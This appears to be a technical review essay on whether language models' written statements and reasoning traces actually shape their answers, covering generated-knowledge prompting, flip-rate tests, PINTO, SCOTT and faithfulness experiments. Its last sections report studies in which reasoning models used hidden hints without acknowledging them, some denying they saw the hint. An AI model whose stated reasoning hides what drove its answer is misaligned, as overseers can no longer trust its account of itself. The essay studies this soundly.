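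Larger models can still select knowledge because it resembles the question's topic. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven leading models on well-known puzzles and slightly altered versions of them. On the altered versions, the models often repeated the reasoning for the original puzzle and rarely adjusted it. Every sentence of that reasoning could be true of the original puzzle without helping to solve the altered one. This resembles Bian and colleagues' guess that ChatGPT matched keywords and topics when it listed the knowledge needed to answer a question, though logic puzzles are very different from everyday questions.

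Stronger models can also fail because they know too much about the subject. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) had models judge definitions with an essential part removed. One concerned a standby component that takes over when the main one fails. GPT-5.2, with reasoning switched on, included the missing condition when it restated the definition in its reasoning, then accepted the incomplete version as correct. When judging a definition of demand paging, in which a computer loads parts of a program into memory only when the program refers to them, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote down that condition but approved a definition that lacked it.

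In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a faulty definition that at least one model without reasoning had rejected. The researchers picked these cases because the reasoning models failed, so the cases don't show how often this happens or that reasoning makes models worse overall. The task was to judge each definition as written, though one could defend the verdicts as charitable readings, since a person might well accept a slightly incomplete definition in conversation. The models had already stated the fact that would have exposed the omission, but they used it to fill the gap instead of comparing it with the text.

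## When writing knowledge down lowers accuracy

ChatGPT's results with its own descriptions showed that the net effect of writing knowledge down depends partly on how often the model was right without it. If those descriptions corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the same rates for other models as for ChatGPT, a model that starts at 40% correct would gain 9 percentage points, and one that starts at 90% would lose 15.

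Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Benefit from Knowledge Introspection in Commonsense Reasoning*, found such a reversal among five of Meta's Llama models. Each model answered the questions in eight benchmarks directly, then answered them again using statements it had written itself, a method called generated knowledge prompting. The last column of the table is an estimate, explained below.

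| Model | Direct | With its own statements | Change | Change expected from equal rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 54.4 | 57.9 | +3.5 | +3.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 63.9 | 67.4 | +3.5 | +1.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 71.2 | 73.0 | +1.8 | +0.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.6 | 75.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 86.1 | 83.7 | −2.4 | −2.4 |

The average change in accuracy ranges from +3.48 points for the weakest model to −2.37 for the strongest. Writing knowledge down tends to help weak models but often hurts strong ones, especially on easy benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues call this the "introspection paradox."

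Llama-3-70B lost accuracy on six of the eight benchmarks, including 7.4 points on OpenBookQA and 7.3 on QASC, but gained 8.44 points on Winogrande. The statements' content may explain little of that gain, because every other source of statements tested also raised the model's Winogrande score. Even self-talk's templated sentences, which lowered its score on all seven other benchmarks, added 6 points there. Perhaps the direct prompt suits these fill-the-gap questions badly and almost any extra text helps.

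Statements from Crystal-11B, the largest version of the model that Liu and colleagues trained, raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered Llama-3-70B's by 3.0. On QASC, Crystal's statements lowered Llama-3-70B's accuracy by 7.8 points, but Llama-3-70B's own statements lowered it by almost as much, so the drop probably isn't just due to a weaker model writing the statements. The prompt may also contribute, since it tells the model to choose the best answer "based on the given explanations". A model that follows instructions well could follow a bad explanation to a wrong answer it would otherwise have avoided.

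### Gain rate, risk rate and the base rate

Zhao and colleagues split the change in accuracy into two parts. The gain rate is the share of all questions that the model answers incorrectly when asked directly but correctly with a statement, and the risk rate is the share for which the reverse is true. They report that stronger models have a lower gain rate and a higher risk rate.

Both rates are joint probabilities, so they depend on how many wrong and right answers there were to change. If $p$ is the model's direct accuracy, $c$ the share of its wrong answers that statements correct and $s$ the share of its right answers that they spoil, then

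$$\text{gain rate}=(1-p)\,c,\qquad \text{risk rate}=p\,s,\qquad \text{change in accuracy}=(1-p)\,c-p\,s$$

Even if $c$ and $s$ were the same for every model, the gain rate would fall and the risk rate would rise as models improved. Suppose statements always correct about 13.5% of wrong answers and spoil about 4.9% of right ones. Llama-2-7B would then have a gain rate of 6.2% and a risk rate of 2.7%, while Llama-3-70B would have 1.9% and 4.2%. Zhao and colleagues report both trends, and this calculation reproduces them without assuming that stronger models are worse at writing or using statements. Any model with accuracy above about 73% without the statements would become less accurate with them.

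The last column of the table gives the changes in accuracy that these two rates predict. The first and last rows determined the rates, so the predictions necessarily match those rows, and only the three middle rows test them. In all three, the predicted change has the right sign but is too low, by up to 1.8 points.

Across the 40 combinations of model and individual benchmark, a single best-fitting pair of rates accounts for about half the variation in the published changes. This is a generous estimate of the base rate's role, because direct accuracy rises with the model's general ability and the fit would also include any real effect of ability. Still, explaining why the average effect changes sign doesn't require a paradox.

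The other half of the variation still needs explaining. On OpenBookQA and QASC, Llama-3-70B lost more than twice as much accuracy as the equal rates predict, and the statements must have turned at least 8% of its right answers wrong on each. But Llama-2-70B scored 85.8% on ARC-Easy when answering directly, about the same as Llama-3-70B's average, and gained 3.7 points with statements. The statements must have corrected at least a quarter of its wrong answers. None of the five models gained on PIQA, even though Llama-2-7B started at only 60.7%.

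A better test of whether strong models handle statements worse would compare $c$ and $s$ directly across models. $c$ is the gain rate divided by the share of wrong direct answers, and $s$ is the risk rate divided by the share of right ones. Even this comparison is imperfect, because a strong model's few remaining errors are probably harder to correct than a weak model's.

### What counts as a harmful statement

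To find out why some statements lower accuracy, Zhao and colleagues first had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, sort them into useful and harmful ones. It gave each statement a score of 0, 1 or 2 for correctness, and another for relevance to the question and an answer it was shown. The relevance scale closely resembles the categories that experts had applied to Crystal's statements, so a trivial paraphrase of the question and the predicted answer gets the top score.

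Zhao and colleagues called a statement harmful only if both scores were below 2. A true statement therefore counted as useful even if it supported the wrong option, as did a false one that supported the predicted answer. Crystal's sentence about the anemometer would probably have counted as useful just because it was true. "Harmful" in this study means roughly "neither clearly true nor clearly helpful", not that the statement changed the model's answer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that model annotations may miss subtle relationships.

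### Statements that lean on a few words

When a transformer computes a token, it uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens to different degrees. Zhao and colleagues estimated how much each token of the question influenced each token of the statement through attention. In some layers, the question's influence was stronger and more concentrated for harmful statements.

They measured the concentration with entropy. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of the total influence that runs from question token $j$ to statement token $i$, for a statement of $K$ tokens and a question of $Q$ tokens:

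$$H_{\text{norm}}=\frac{-\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\log P_{ij}}{\log(KQ)}$$

The result is 1 if every pair of tokens has an equal share of the influence and 0 if a single pair has all of it. If one of eight pairs has half the influence and the other seven share the rest equally, the result is about 0.80. Harmful statements had lower values than useful ones.

In one example, the question was what kind of friends a man never visits because he fears illness. Llama-2-7B wrote "The man had a fear of hospitals." This repeats the start of the question with one word changed and gives no information about which friends he would avoid. For a question about a fighter who regrets taking a fight when he sees what his opponent is like, the model wrote that opponents in a fight usually have a weapon. When the question was what reading newspapers helps one practise, the influence was more evenly spread, and the model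 wrote that reading improves vocabulary and comprehension.

These comparisons don't show that narrow attention causes bad statements, because a question with one striking word and an unusual answer could produce both. Zhao and colleagues also measured entropy in the layer where the influence differed most between useful and harmful statements, which probably makes the contrast look larger than in a typical layer.

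### Filtering and rewriting the statements

The proposed remedy, the Adaptive Introspection Strategy, does not change the model's parameters. Its first stage uses two internal signals to try to detect bad statements.

One signal is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities while it writes. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy at that point is 1 bit. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it falls to 0.47 bits. Zhao and colleagues treat low entropy as a sign that a statement is correct. The other signal is the similarity between the question and the statement. To compute it, they average the network's final internal vectors for each text and take the cosine of the angle between the two averages.

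The program rescales both scores using their mean and variance on the benchmark's training questions, then discards statements that score below a threshold. The threshold depends on the model's general ability and the benchmark's difficulty, so a strong model on an easy benchmark mostly answers directly.

Neither signal measures whether a statement is true. A false statement such as "Bats are blind" would pass the entropy test if the model generated it with high confidence. The similarity test could even favour the kind of failure that the attention analysis found, since "The man had a fear of hospitals" shares most of its words with the question.

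In the second stage, the model rewrites the discarded statements with its attention spread more evenly. Each layer contains several attention mechanisms, or heads, that work in parallel. Where $H_i$ is the entropy of head $i$'s attention and $H_i^{\max}$ its highest possible value, the program divides that head's raw attention scores by a temperature

$$\tau_i=1+1.7\left(1-\frac{H_i}{H_i^{\max}}\right)$$

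before turning them into weights. A head that already spreads its attention evenly has a temperature of 1 and doesn't change. One that gives three tokens weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 gets a temperature of about 2.1, and its weights become roughly 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. The program does this in six to eight layers and checks the new statement as it did the old one.

DeepSeek-V3's average scores for harmful statements rose after rewriting, from 0.31 to 1.38 for correctness and from 0.63 to 1.24 for relevance. But the original statements had been selected for their low scores, so a second attempt would tend to score higher even without any change in attention. Useful statements should likewise score lower after rewriting, and they did. The published comparison doesn't include an ordinary second attempt, so we can't tell from it how much smoothing the attention contributed.

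| Model | Direct | Own statements, unfiltered | Reasoning trace | Filter only | Filter and rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 54.4 | 57.9 | 51.2 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 63.9 | 67.4 | 61.0 | 67.3 | 67.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | 71.2 | 73.0 | 71.6 | 72.5 | 73.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 76.2 | 77.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 86.1 | 83.7 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 86.6 |

The full remedy is more accurate than direct answering for all five models, most clearly for Llama-2-13B. For Llama-2-7B, it is less accurate than using every statement, so the filter must discard some statements that would have helped.

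For Llama-3-70B, the remedy mainly prevents a loss of accuracy. With it, the model scores 86.6%, half a point above direct answering and level with an ordinary reasoning trace prompted without examples. With filtering alone, scores on seven of the eight benchmarks stay within a point of direct answering, as one would expect if the model answered most questions as it would have without a statement. But on Winogrande, the full remedy keeps only 2.4 of the 8.4 points gained from unfiltered statements. Using statements on Winogrande and direct answers everywhere else would have averaged about 87.2%, although nobody could have known to do that without seeing the results.

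### Reasoning traces and single facts

These Llama models date from 2023 and 2024. Developers have since trained models with reinforcement learning to write a long reasoning trace before answering, and many of these models let the user switch the trace off. Researchers can therefore compare the same parameters with and without the trace.

One might expect a trace to help with arithmetic but not with a question that needs a single fact, such as the year of an award. For most of the larger models, it does help with such facts. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, compared the two modes on SimpleQA's obscure facts, and Ma and Hewitt compared them on TriviaQA. (The first paper's Zhao is not the author of the Llama study.)

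| Model | Benchmark | Without a trace | With a trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | SimpleQA | 20.1 | 41.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | SimpleQA | 15.0 | 22.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SimpleQA | 12.6 | 22.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SimpleQA | 23.0 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | SimpleQA | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | TriviaQA | 45.2 | 60.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | TriviaQA | 41.4 | 55.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | TriviaQA | 11.8 | 12.7 |

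The two models that gained least on each benchmark include the weakest, which probably lacks many of the facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could complete it from the preceding passage without writing a trace. They counted it as known only if the model could answer two differently worded questions about it in each direction, such as where Oasis played their first show and which band first played at that club.

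GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without a reasoning trace, but only 11% to 12% with one. With a trace, the models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but didn't directly know, and only 5% to 20% of those they hadn't encoded. They also answered more consistently with a trace, which suggests that the improvement isn't mainly due to lucky variation between attempts.

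Gekhman and colleagues found that questions labelled as complex didn't benefit more from reasoning than simple ones, so the gain doesn't seem to come mainly from breaking a problem into steps. Writing "Let me think." once put the model in reasoning mode but helped less than repeating it to the length of the original trace. The extra length itself must have contributed. On SimpleQA-Verified, the corrected version of the benchmark, the benefit of filler grew until about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

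The related facts from a trace also helped more than filler of the same length. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name without a trace and named the seventh king with only filler. It named the right king when the input included the earlier kings from its own trace.

### False facts along the way

Recalling related facts can also bring in false ones. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 100 traces per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash and checked each recalled fact with a second call to the model, this time with access to web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces with only true facts ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, which asks simple template questions about people and things, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

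Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so these gaps overstate the effect of the false facts. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared traces for the same question. They plotted the share of correct answers after false facts against the share after true ones and fitted lines with slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. They would expect a slope of 1 if false facts made no difference. The lower slopes suggest some harm, but random error would also lower the slope, and some of the shares come from as few as ten traces. The experiment didn't alter any facts, so poor recall could also have caused the false fact and the wrong answer separately.

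Selecting traces by their facts might still be useful. In a simulation on SimpleQA-Verified, keeping only traces containing at least one recalled fact raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 30.2%. Also requiring every recalled fact to be true raised it to 31.3%. Unlike the entropy filter for Llama, this filter needs an outside check of the facts.

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably correct an early mistake. Zhao, Hooi and Ng tested 14 models at different trace lengths and found that, once reasoning was switched on, lengthening the trace rarely improved accuracy consistently. For several models, it produced more false answers. When they raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort on SimpleQA, 95% of the new false answers were to questions it had previously declined. In one trace, the model invented supporting details as its wording went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which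 was the wrong year.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng interpret this as confirmation bias. They also report that the wrong answer first appeared earlier at high effort, on average 17% of the way through the trace instead of 46%. But the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more text. The repeated invention of support is better evidence of confirmation bias than where the wrong answer first appeared.

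### Traces on commonsense tasks

Reasoning traces that help a model recall obscure facts may not help much with commonsense. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) found, across 20 datasets and 14 models, large gains mainly on maths and logic and much smaller gains elsewhere. The Llama results fit this pattern. Reasoning traces lowered the two weakest models' scores by about 3 points and added at most half a point for the other three. Llama-3-70B gained its half point only because of Winogrande, as its average over the other seven benchmarks fell slightly.

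Newer evidence is also mixed. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of social understanding in persuasive conversations, turning the trace on raised the 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3.5 from 35.75% to 41.25% on emotions but lowered it from 73.75% to 66.5% on intentions. The 397-billion version rose from 41.0% to 48.75% on emotions and also slipped on intentions. *PerSo* suggests that emotions depend on subtler cues, which a trace can work through. Another possible explanation is that both models had many more wrong answers to correct on emotions. *SyntaxBench* (2026) shows a similar limit outside commonsense, as a trace made essentially no difference to Gemma4-31B on four letter-manipulation tasks that it could already do almost perfectly.

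If a trace helps at all, a short one may be enough. *DynamicMind* (2025) compared quick, normal and slow modes of answering. It found that the quick mode did reasonably well on commonsense questions, and that the normal mode did better with only a few more tokens.

The answer format probably accounts for some of the difference between commonsense and obscure facts. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked in the order of the source text but only 74% when asked in reverse. When the models could choose from listed options, as they can on most commonsense benchmarks, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Better recall did seem to help a little on StrategyQA, where the answer is yes or no but the question doesn't spell out the facts needed. After Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B only on TriviaQA, its StrategyQA accuracy rose from 71.5%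 to 74.5%.

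## Testing whether the answer depends on the statement

A model may answer more accurately after writing down knowledge even if its answers don't depend on what it wrote. Filler text alone, for example, made Gemini 2.5 Flash more accurate. A model may also choose an option first and then write a statement to support it, as with the smuggled answers in Crystal's training. If a statement lowers accuracy, though, it must have affected the answers that became wrong. To test whether an answer depends on a statement, experimenters keep the question fixed and change the statement.

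### Five ways to change "Cows produce milk"

The table uses made-up numbers to show how three invented models might respond when an experimenter edits the statement for the cow question. Each cell gives the model's preferred option and its probability.

| Statement in the input | Model that uses the statement | Model that has already settled its answer | Model that any extra text helps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
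| Original: "Cows produce milk." | nutritious fluid, 0.70 | nutritious fluid, 0.90 | nutritious fluid, 0.60 |
| Removed | pork, 0.45 | nutritious fluid, 0.88 | pork, 0.50 |
| Irrelevant: "Trains run on rails." | pork, 0.44 | nutritious fluid, 0.88 | nutritious fluid, 0.57 |
| Paraphrased: "Milk is made by cows." | nutritious fluid, 0.68 | nutritious fluid, 0.90 | nutritious fluid, 0.60 |
| With an error: "Cows produce wool." | pork, 0.41 | nutritious fluid, 0.87 | nutritious fluid, 0.58 |
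| Reversed: "Cows produce corn." | corn, 0.46 | nutritious fluid, 0.84 | nutritious fluid, 0.55 |

Removing the statement shows how the model answers from the question alone. If the answer changes, the statement affected it. But removal takes away both the fact and the extra text, so this test can't distinguish the first model from the third. Replacing the statement with the sentence about trains can, because it keeps extra text in the prompt without the relevant fact.

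Paraphrasing the statement should not change the answer. If it does, the model may be responding to particular words, as it would if Crystal's two modes had developed a private code. The answer may also just be unstable, in which case changes after the other edits are weaker evidence that it depends on the statement.

"Cows produce wool" keeps the subject and sentence form but no longer supports "nutritious fluid". This rules out the possibility that any sentence about what cows produce would have had the same effect. The reversed statement is a stricter test because the experimenter predicts which option the model should switch to. That option shouldn't be the one the model chooses without a statement. Given "Cows produce pork", the first model would have answered "pork", but it also gives that answer without a statement.

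Removing the statement can fail to reveal dependence when the model has two sources for the same fact. A model that already holds the fact about milk may answer correctly with or without the statement. Reversing the statement makes the two sources conflict. The second model still keeps its answer, but the probability of that answer falls from 0.90 to 0.84, so the statement has a small influence that a count of changed answers would miss.

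An answer can clearly depend on a statement even if the model didn't use the statement as a premise. If a model writes "Nutritious fluid comes from cows", changing this to "Corn comes from cows" will probably change the answer, because the sentence names the answer. Experimenters should count such statements separately. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) makes the related point that a trace can help a model reach the right answer to a mathematics problem without being a valid derivation of it.

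### Flip rates

The flip rate is the share of questions on which an edit changes the model's answer. For $N$ questions, with $k_i$ the statement for question $q_i$, $e(k_i)$ the edited statement and $\hat a$ the model's answer, it is

$$F_e=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\!\left[\hat a(q_i,e(k_i))\neq\hat a(q_i,k_i)\right]$$

The bracket is 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. The flip rate for paraphrases is a useful baseline. If reversing the statement changes 45 of 100 answers and paraphrasing it changes 10, the content accounts for about 35 of the 45 changes. For the reversed statement, one can also count only the answers that change to the option it supports.

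*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) uses this stricter count. Its experiment changes one intermediate value in a task, and a program computes the answer that should follow. It also uses a separate edit that preserves the meaning as a placebo. Commonsense questions have no such program, so someone has to judge which option "Cows produce corn" supports.

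Flip rates can be high even when accuracy barely changes. In the study by Bian and colleagues, ChatGPT's own descriptions changed at least 23% of its answers but raised its accuracy by less than two percentage points.

The choice of questions matters too. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tests only traces that end in a correct answer, which it describes as standard practice for separating the quality of the reasoning from failure at the task, while *Correctness Conditioning as Selection* tests all traces. For knowledge statements, keeping only correct answers would discard cases like Crystal's answer about the anemometer. It would also favour questions the model could answer without help, which probably lowers the flip rate.

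*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites a broader objection by Parcalabescu and Frank, who argue that existing faithfulness tests measure the consistency of a model's outputs rather than its internal workings. That is fair, but a flip rate can show from outputs alone that a statement made a difference, though not how it did so.

### When the model knows better

A model that reads "Cows produce corn" and still answers "nutritious fluid" may have ignored the sentence, or it may have sensibly rejected it because it conflicts with what the model already believes about cows. Both cases count as no flip, so a low flip rate for false statements is ambiguous. The rate should also fall as models learn more, even if they use true statements just as much as before.

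Removing the statement helps to distinguish these cases. A model that uses true statements and rejects false ones should still lose confidence when "Cows produce milk" is removed, unless it could answer without it. Another way to test this is to replace the statement with a true one that favours a different answer. For example, "Milk from cows can be organic" favours the option "can be organic", and a model can't reject it as false.

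Experimenters could also ask what comes from dromps, an invented animal. A model has no reason to reject either "Dromps produce milk" or "Dromps produce corn", so this test would show whether it can answer from a statement at all, though it wouldn't establish that the model did so for cows.

In a longer trace, the model can correct an error openly. If it continues "but cows don't produce corn", it has clearly taken the sentence into account, so the unchanged answer is not a failure of faithfulness.

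### Training for dependence: PINTO

Researchers can also train a model to rely on the text it receives. *PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) uses two models. GPT-NeoX, whose 20 billion parameters stay fixed, writes a short justification (a "rationale") for every option. A T5 model with 220 million parameters then scores each option with its rationale in the input. For the cow question, GPT-NeoX would have to write rationales for pork, rice and corn as well as for nutritious fluid, which keeps it from choosing the answer in advance. The method assumes that accurate knowledge supporting a wrong option is hard to find.

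The T5 model trains on the correct answers in the usual way, but also on damaged rationales. The program either hides the rationale or replaces 30% of its tokens with random ones, and then softens the target. With $Q$ equal to 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, the new target is

$$Q'(a)=(1-\epsilon)\,Q(a)+\frac{\epsilon}{|A|}$$

when the program mixes in equal probabilities for all the options in $A$. With five options and an $\epsilon$ of 0.5, chosen here for illustration, the target is 0.6 for the correct answer and 0.1 for each of the others. The correct answer remains the most probable for any $\epsilon$ below 1. So PINTO learns to be less confident when the rationale is bad, but it never learns to change its answer.

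| Benchmark | Accuracy without rationales | Accuracy with rationales, ordinary training | Accuracy, PINTO | Simulatability, ordinary training | Simulatability, PINTO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CommonsenseQA | 58.68 | 59.48 | 61.67 | 18.75 | 24.22 |
| StrategyQA | 58.12 | 57.11 | 60.87 | 1.50 | 3.35 |
| OpenBookQA | 55.85 | 56.65 | 58.85 | 17.03 | 18.02 |
| QASC | 35.58 | 37.50 | 37.82 | 37.91 | 38.98 |

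Simulatability measures how much the rationale helps a separate model predict the answer. PINTO improves it on all four benchmarks, but computing it doesn't involve editing the rationale, so it shows that the answer is associated with the rationale, not that the answer depends on it. Simulatability can also be low for harmless reasons. GPT-3 with a reasoning trace reached 73.50% on CommonsenseQA with a simulatability of only 1.38, perhaps because the separate model can already predict a strong model's answers from the question.

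A more direct test gave the T5 model rationales that GPT-NeoX had written for a different question with the same options. PINTO's accuracy fell by 2.62 points on CommonsenseQA and 1.55 on OpenBookQA, compared with 0.88 and 0.35 after ordinary training. PINTO therefore increased the model's dependence on rationales, but from a very low level. With rationales for the wrong question, it still got about 59% of the CommonsenseQA questions right, slightly more than the model without rationales. More answers may have changed than these figures show, because newly correct answers would offset newly wrong ones.

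### Training for dependence: SCOTT

A year later, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, did require a different answer. GPT-NeoX writes a rationale for the correct answer and another for a randomly chosen wrong one. A T5 model with three billion parameters learns to write the correct rationale and answer. It also learns to give the wrong answer $a'$ when it receives the rationale $r'$ for it, by minimizing

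$$L_{\text{counterfactual}}=-\log p(a'\mid q,r')$$

For the cow question, this would train the model to answer "corn" after a rationale for corn. The same question then has different correct answers depending on the rationale, so the model can't get them all right from the question alone.

This works only if the rationales support their answers. In a sample of 100 rationales from GPT-3, Wang and colleagues found that 42% added no information and 37% didn't justify the answer. They therefore had GPT-NeoX choose each token $t$ by a score that compares its probability under the given answer $a$ with its probability under another answer $b$:

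$$\log p(t\mid a)+\log\frac{p(t\mid a)}{p(t\mid b)}$$

The second term favours words that fit one answer and not the other. On StrategyQA, annotators judged that 63% of the resulting rationales supported the answer, compared with 48% for ordinary generation, although the annotators agreed only weakly with each other (a kappa of 0.26). The score would also favour a sentence that names the answer, so some of the improvement may come from rationales that state the answer without supporting it.

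When Wang and colleagues replaced half the tokens in the rationales, a model trained on human explanations lost as little as 1.1 points on CommonsenseQA, so its answers were largely independent of the rationales. The models trained on contrastive rationales dropped more, and counterfactual training made the drop larger still. They also gained more from improved rationales, but GPT-NeoX wrote those rationales with the correct answer in its input, so part of the gain could come from copying.

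Counterfactual training didn't noticeably lower accuracy. In the Crystal paper's comparison, SCOTT scores 75.40% on CommonsenseQA and 65.00% on QASC, while Liu and colleagues' direct-answering model of the same size scores 76.99% and 67.82%. The direct-answering model was trained on ten datasets, so the difference may be unrelated to rationales. In the SCOTT experiments, larger models were more accurate but less faithful.

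A keyword at the start of each training example marks its rationale as ordinary or counterfactual. The model could therefore learn to follow rationales only after the counterfactual keyword. Its greater sensitivity to damaged rationales suggests that it also follows them after the ordinary keyword, at least partly. A model that has learned to answer "corn" whenever a rationale favours corn will score well on reversed statements, but it will also be easier to mislead.

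### Truncating and corrupting reasoning traces

The best-known experiments on dependence use whole reasoning traces. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They collected 100 traces per question, with an average of four sentences each.

In the truncation test, the researchers cut each trace after every sentence in turn and had the model answer from what remained. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence, the later sentences didn't determine that answer. In the error test, another model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued the trace from there. The two middle columns show roughly how often the answer differed from the one after the full trace, averaged over all the cuts or inserted mistakes.

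| Benchmark | Truncation | Inserted mistake | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how an everyday text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |

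Having a trace changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on OpenBookQA and both ARC sets, compared with more than 60% on AQuA. Where the model could already answer, it would usually have given the same answer without the trace. HellaSwag was the exception among the everyday tasks, because its answers depended on the trace more than OpenBookQA's did, even though the trace lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on HellaSwag and raised it on OpenBookQA.

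The error test has the weakness described above. The model writes the rest of the trace, so it can correct the mistake there, and its unchanged answer then looks as if it ignored the trace. Lanham and colleagues also estimate only that at least 80% of the inserted mistakes were plausible. A changed answer need not follow from the mistake either. In their AQuA example, the altered trace arrives at 6%, which isn't an option, and the model chooses 4.67%. They describe this as picking the closest option, but the correct answer, 7.2%, is slightly closer to 6%.

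Rewording the traces barely affected accuracy, which counts against a hidden code in the phrasing. Replacing them with rows of dots brought no gain, so in this model extra computation alone didn't explain the benefit. (The filler that later helped Gemini 2.5 Flash went to a model trained to reason at length.)

On seven of the eight benchmarks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after a reasoning trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Larger models can answer more questions directly, so they need the trace less. Lanham and colleagues stress that they had no independent way to observe the model's actual reasoning. Each test can rule out one way a trace might be unfaithful, but passing them all wouldn't prove that it is faithful.

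Newer experiments control the edits more tightly. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) has a model paraphrase a mathematical trace, keeping all the information but leaving out the final answer. For the error test, the model must write a plausible but wrong next step in the style of the earlier steps, so that it doesn't stand out by its form.

### Causes that the trace doesn't mention

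Editing a trace can't reveal a cause that the trace leaves out, so Turpin and colleagues (2023) changed the prompt instead. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) describes one set-up in which the correct answer is always option (a). According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), biasing text of this kind significantly shifted the models' answers, but their traces didn't mention it.

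In the cow question, option (a) is "pork". Suppose a model picks up the pattern, writes "Farmers raise cows for meat" and answers "pork". The sentence is true, and deleting or reversing it might well change the answer. But a reader still wouldn't learn that the option's position led the model to write the sentence, just as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers never mentioned the position of the stockings.

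Researchers have since repeated this test on models trained to reason. They add a hint, keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, and check whether the trace acknowledges the hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* reports that some reasoning models denied seeing any hint while using it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), 12 reasoning models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 such cases:

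| Model | Hint acknowledged |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% |

These figures come from a language model acting as judge. A second scoring method gave an average of 82.6%, so changing only the method of recognizing an acknowledgement shifts the result by 13 points.

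Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling the remaining traces unfaithful, because a trace condenses a computation spread over a large network and may omit a hint while still including other things that mattered. Their experiments are especially relevant here because the questions come from OpenBookQA, StrategyQA and ARC-Easy. The hint was a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, or black squares marking the correct option.

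With three small models, at least 80% of the traces did not mention the hint that had changed the answer. Many traces that omitted the hint still affected the answer, since replacing one with three dots often changed the answer again. This happened in up to 60% of cases for one small model, and in up to 72% for Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

The researchers also made a model unlearn one step of its trace and then answer without any trace. This resembles removing the fact about milk from the model's parameters instead of its input. For Llama-3.2-3B, unlearning one of the steps changed the answer in at least half the traces they could test this way.

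To see how much of a hint's influence passes through the trace, Zaman and Srivastava combined questions and traces from runs with and without the hint. If $x$ is the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, $c$ and $c_h$ the traces written for each, and $p$ the probability of the hinted answer, the two average effects are

$$\text{direct}=\mathbb E\left[p(x_h,c)-p(x,c)\right],\qquad \text{indirect}=\mathbb E\left[p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)\right]$$

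Suppose "pork" has a probability of 0.10 with neither the hint nor the trace it produced, 0.30 with only the hint and 0.45 with only that trace. The direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.35. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three benchmarks, even when the traces didn't mention the professor. This is good evidence that these traces affected the answers. But a trace that merely named the hinted option would also produce an indirect effect, so the result doesn't show that the model reasoned from the facts it wrote.

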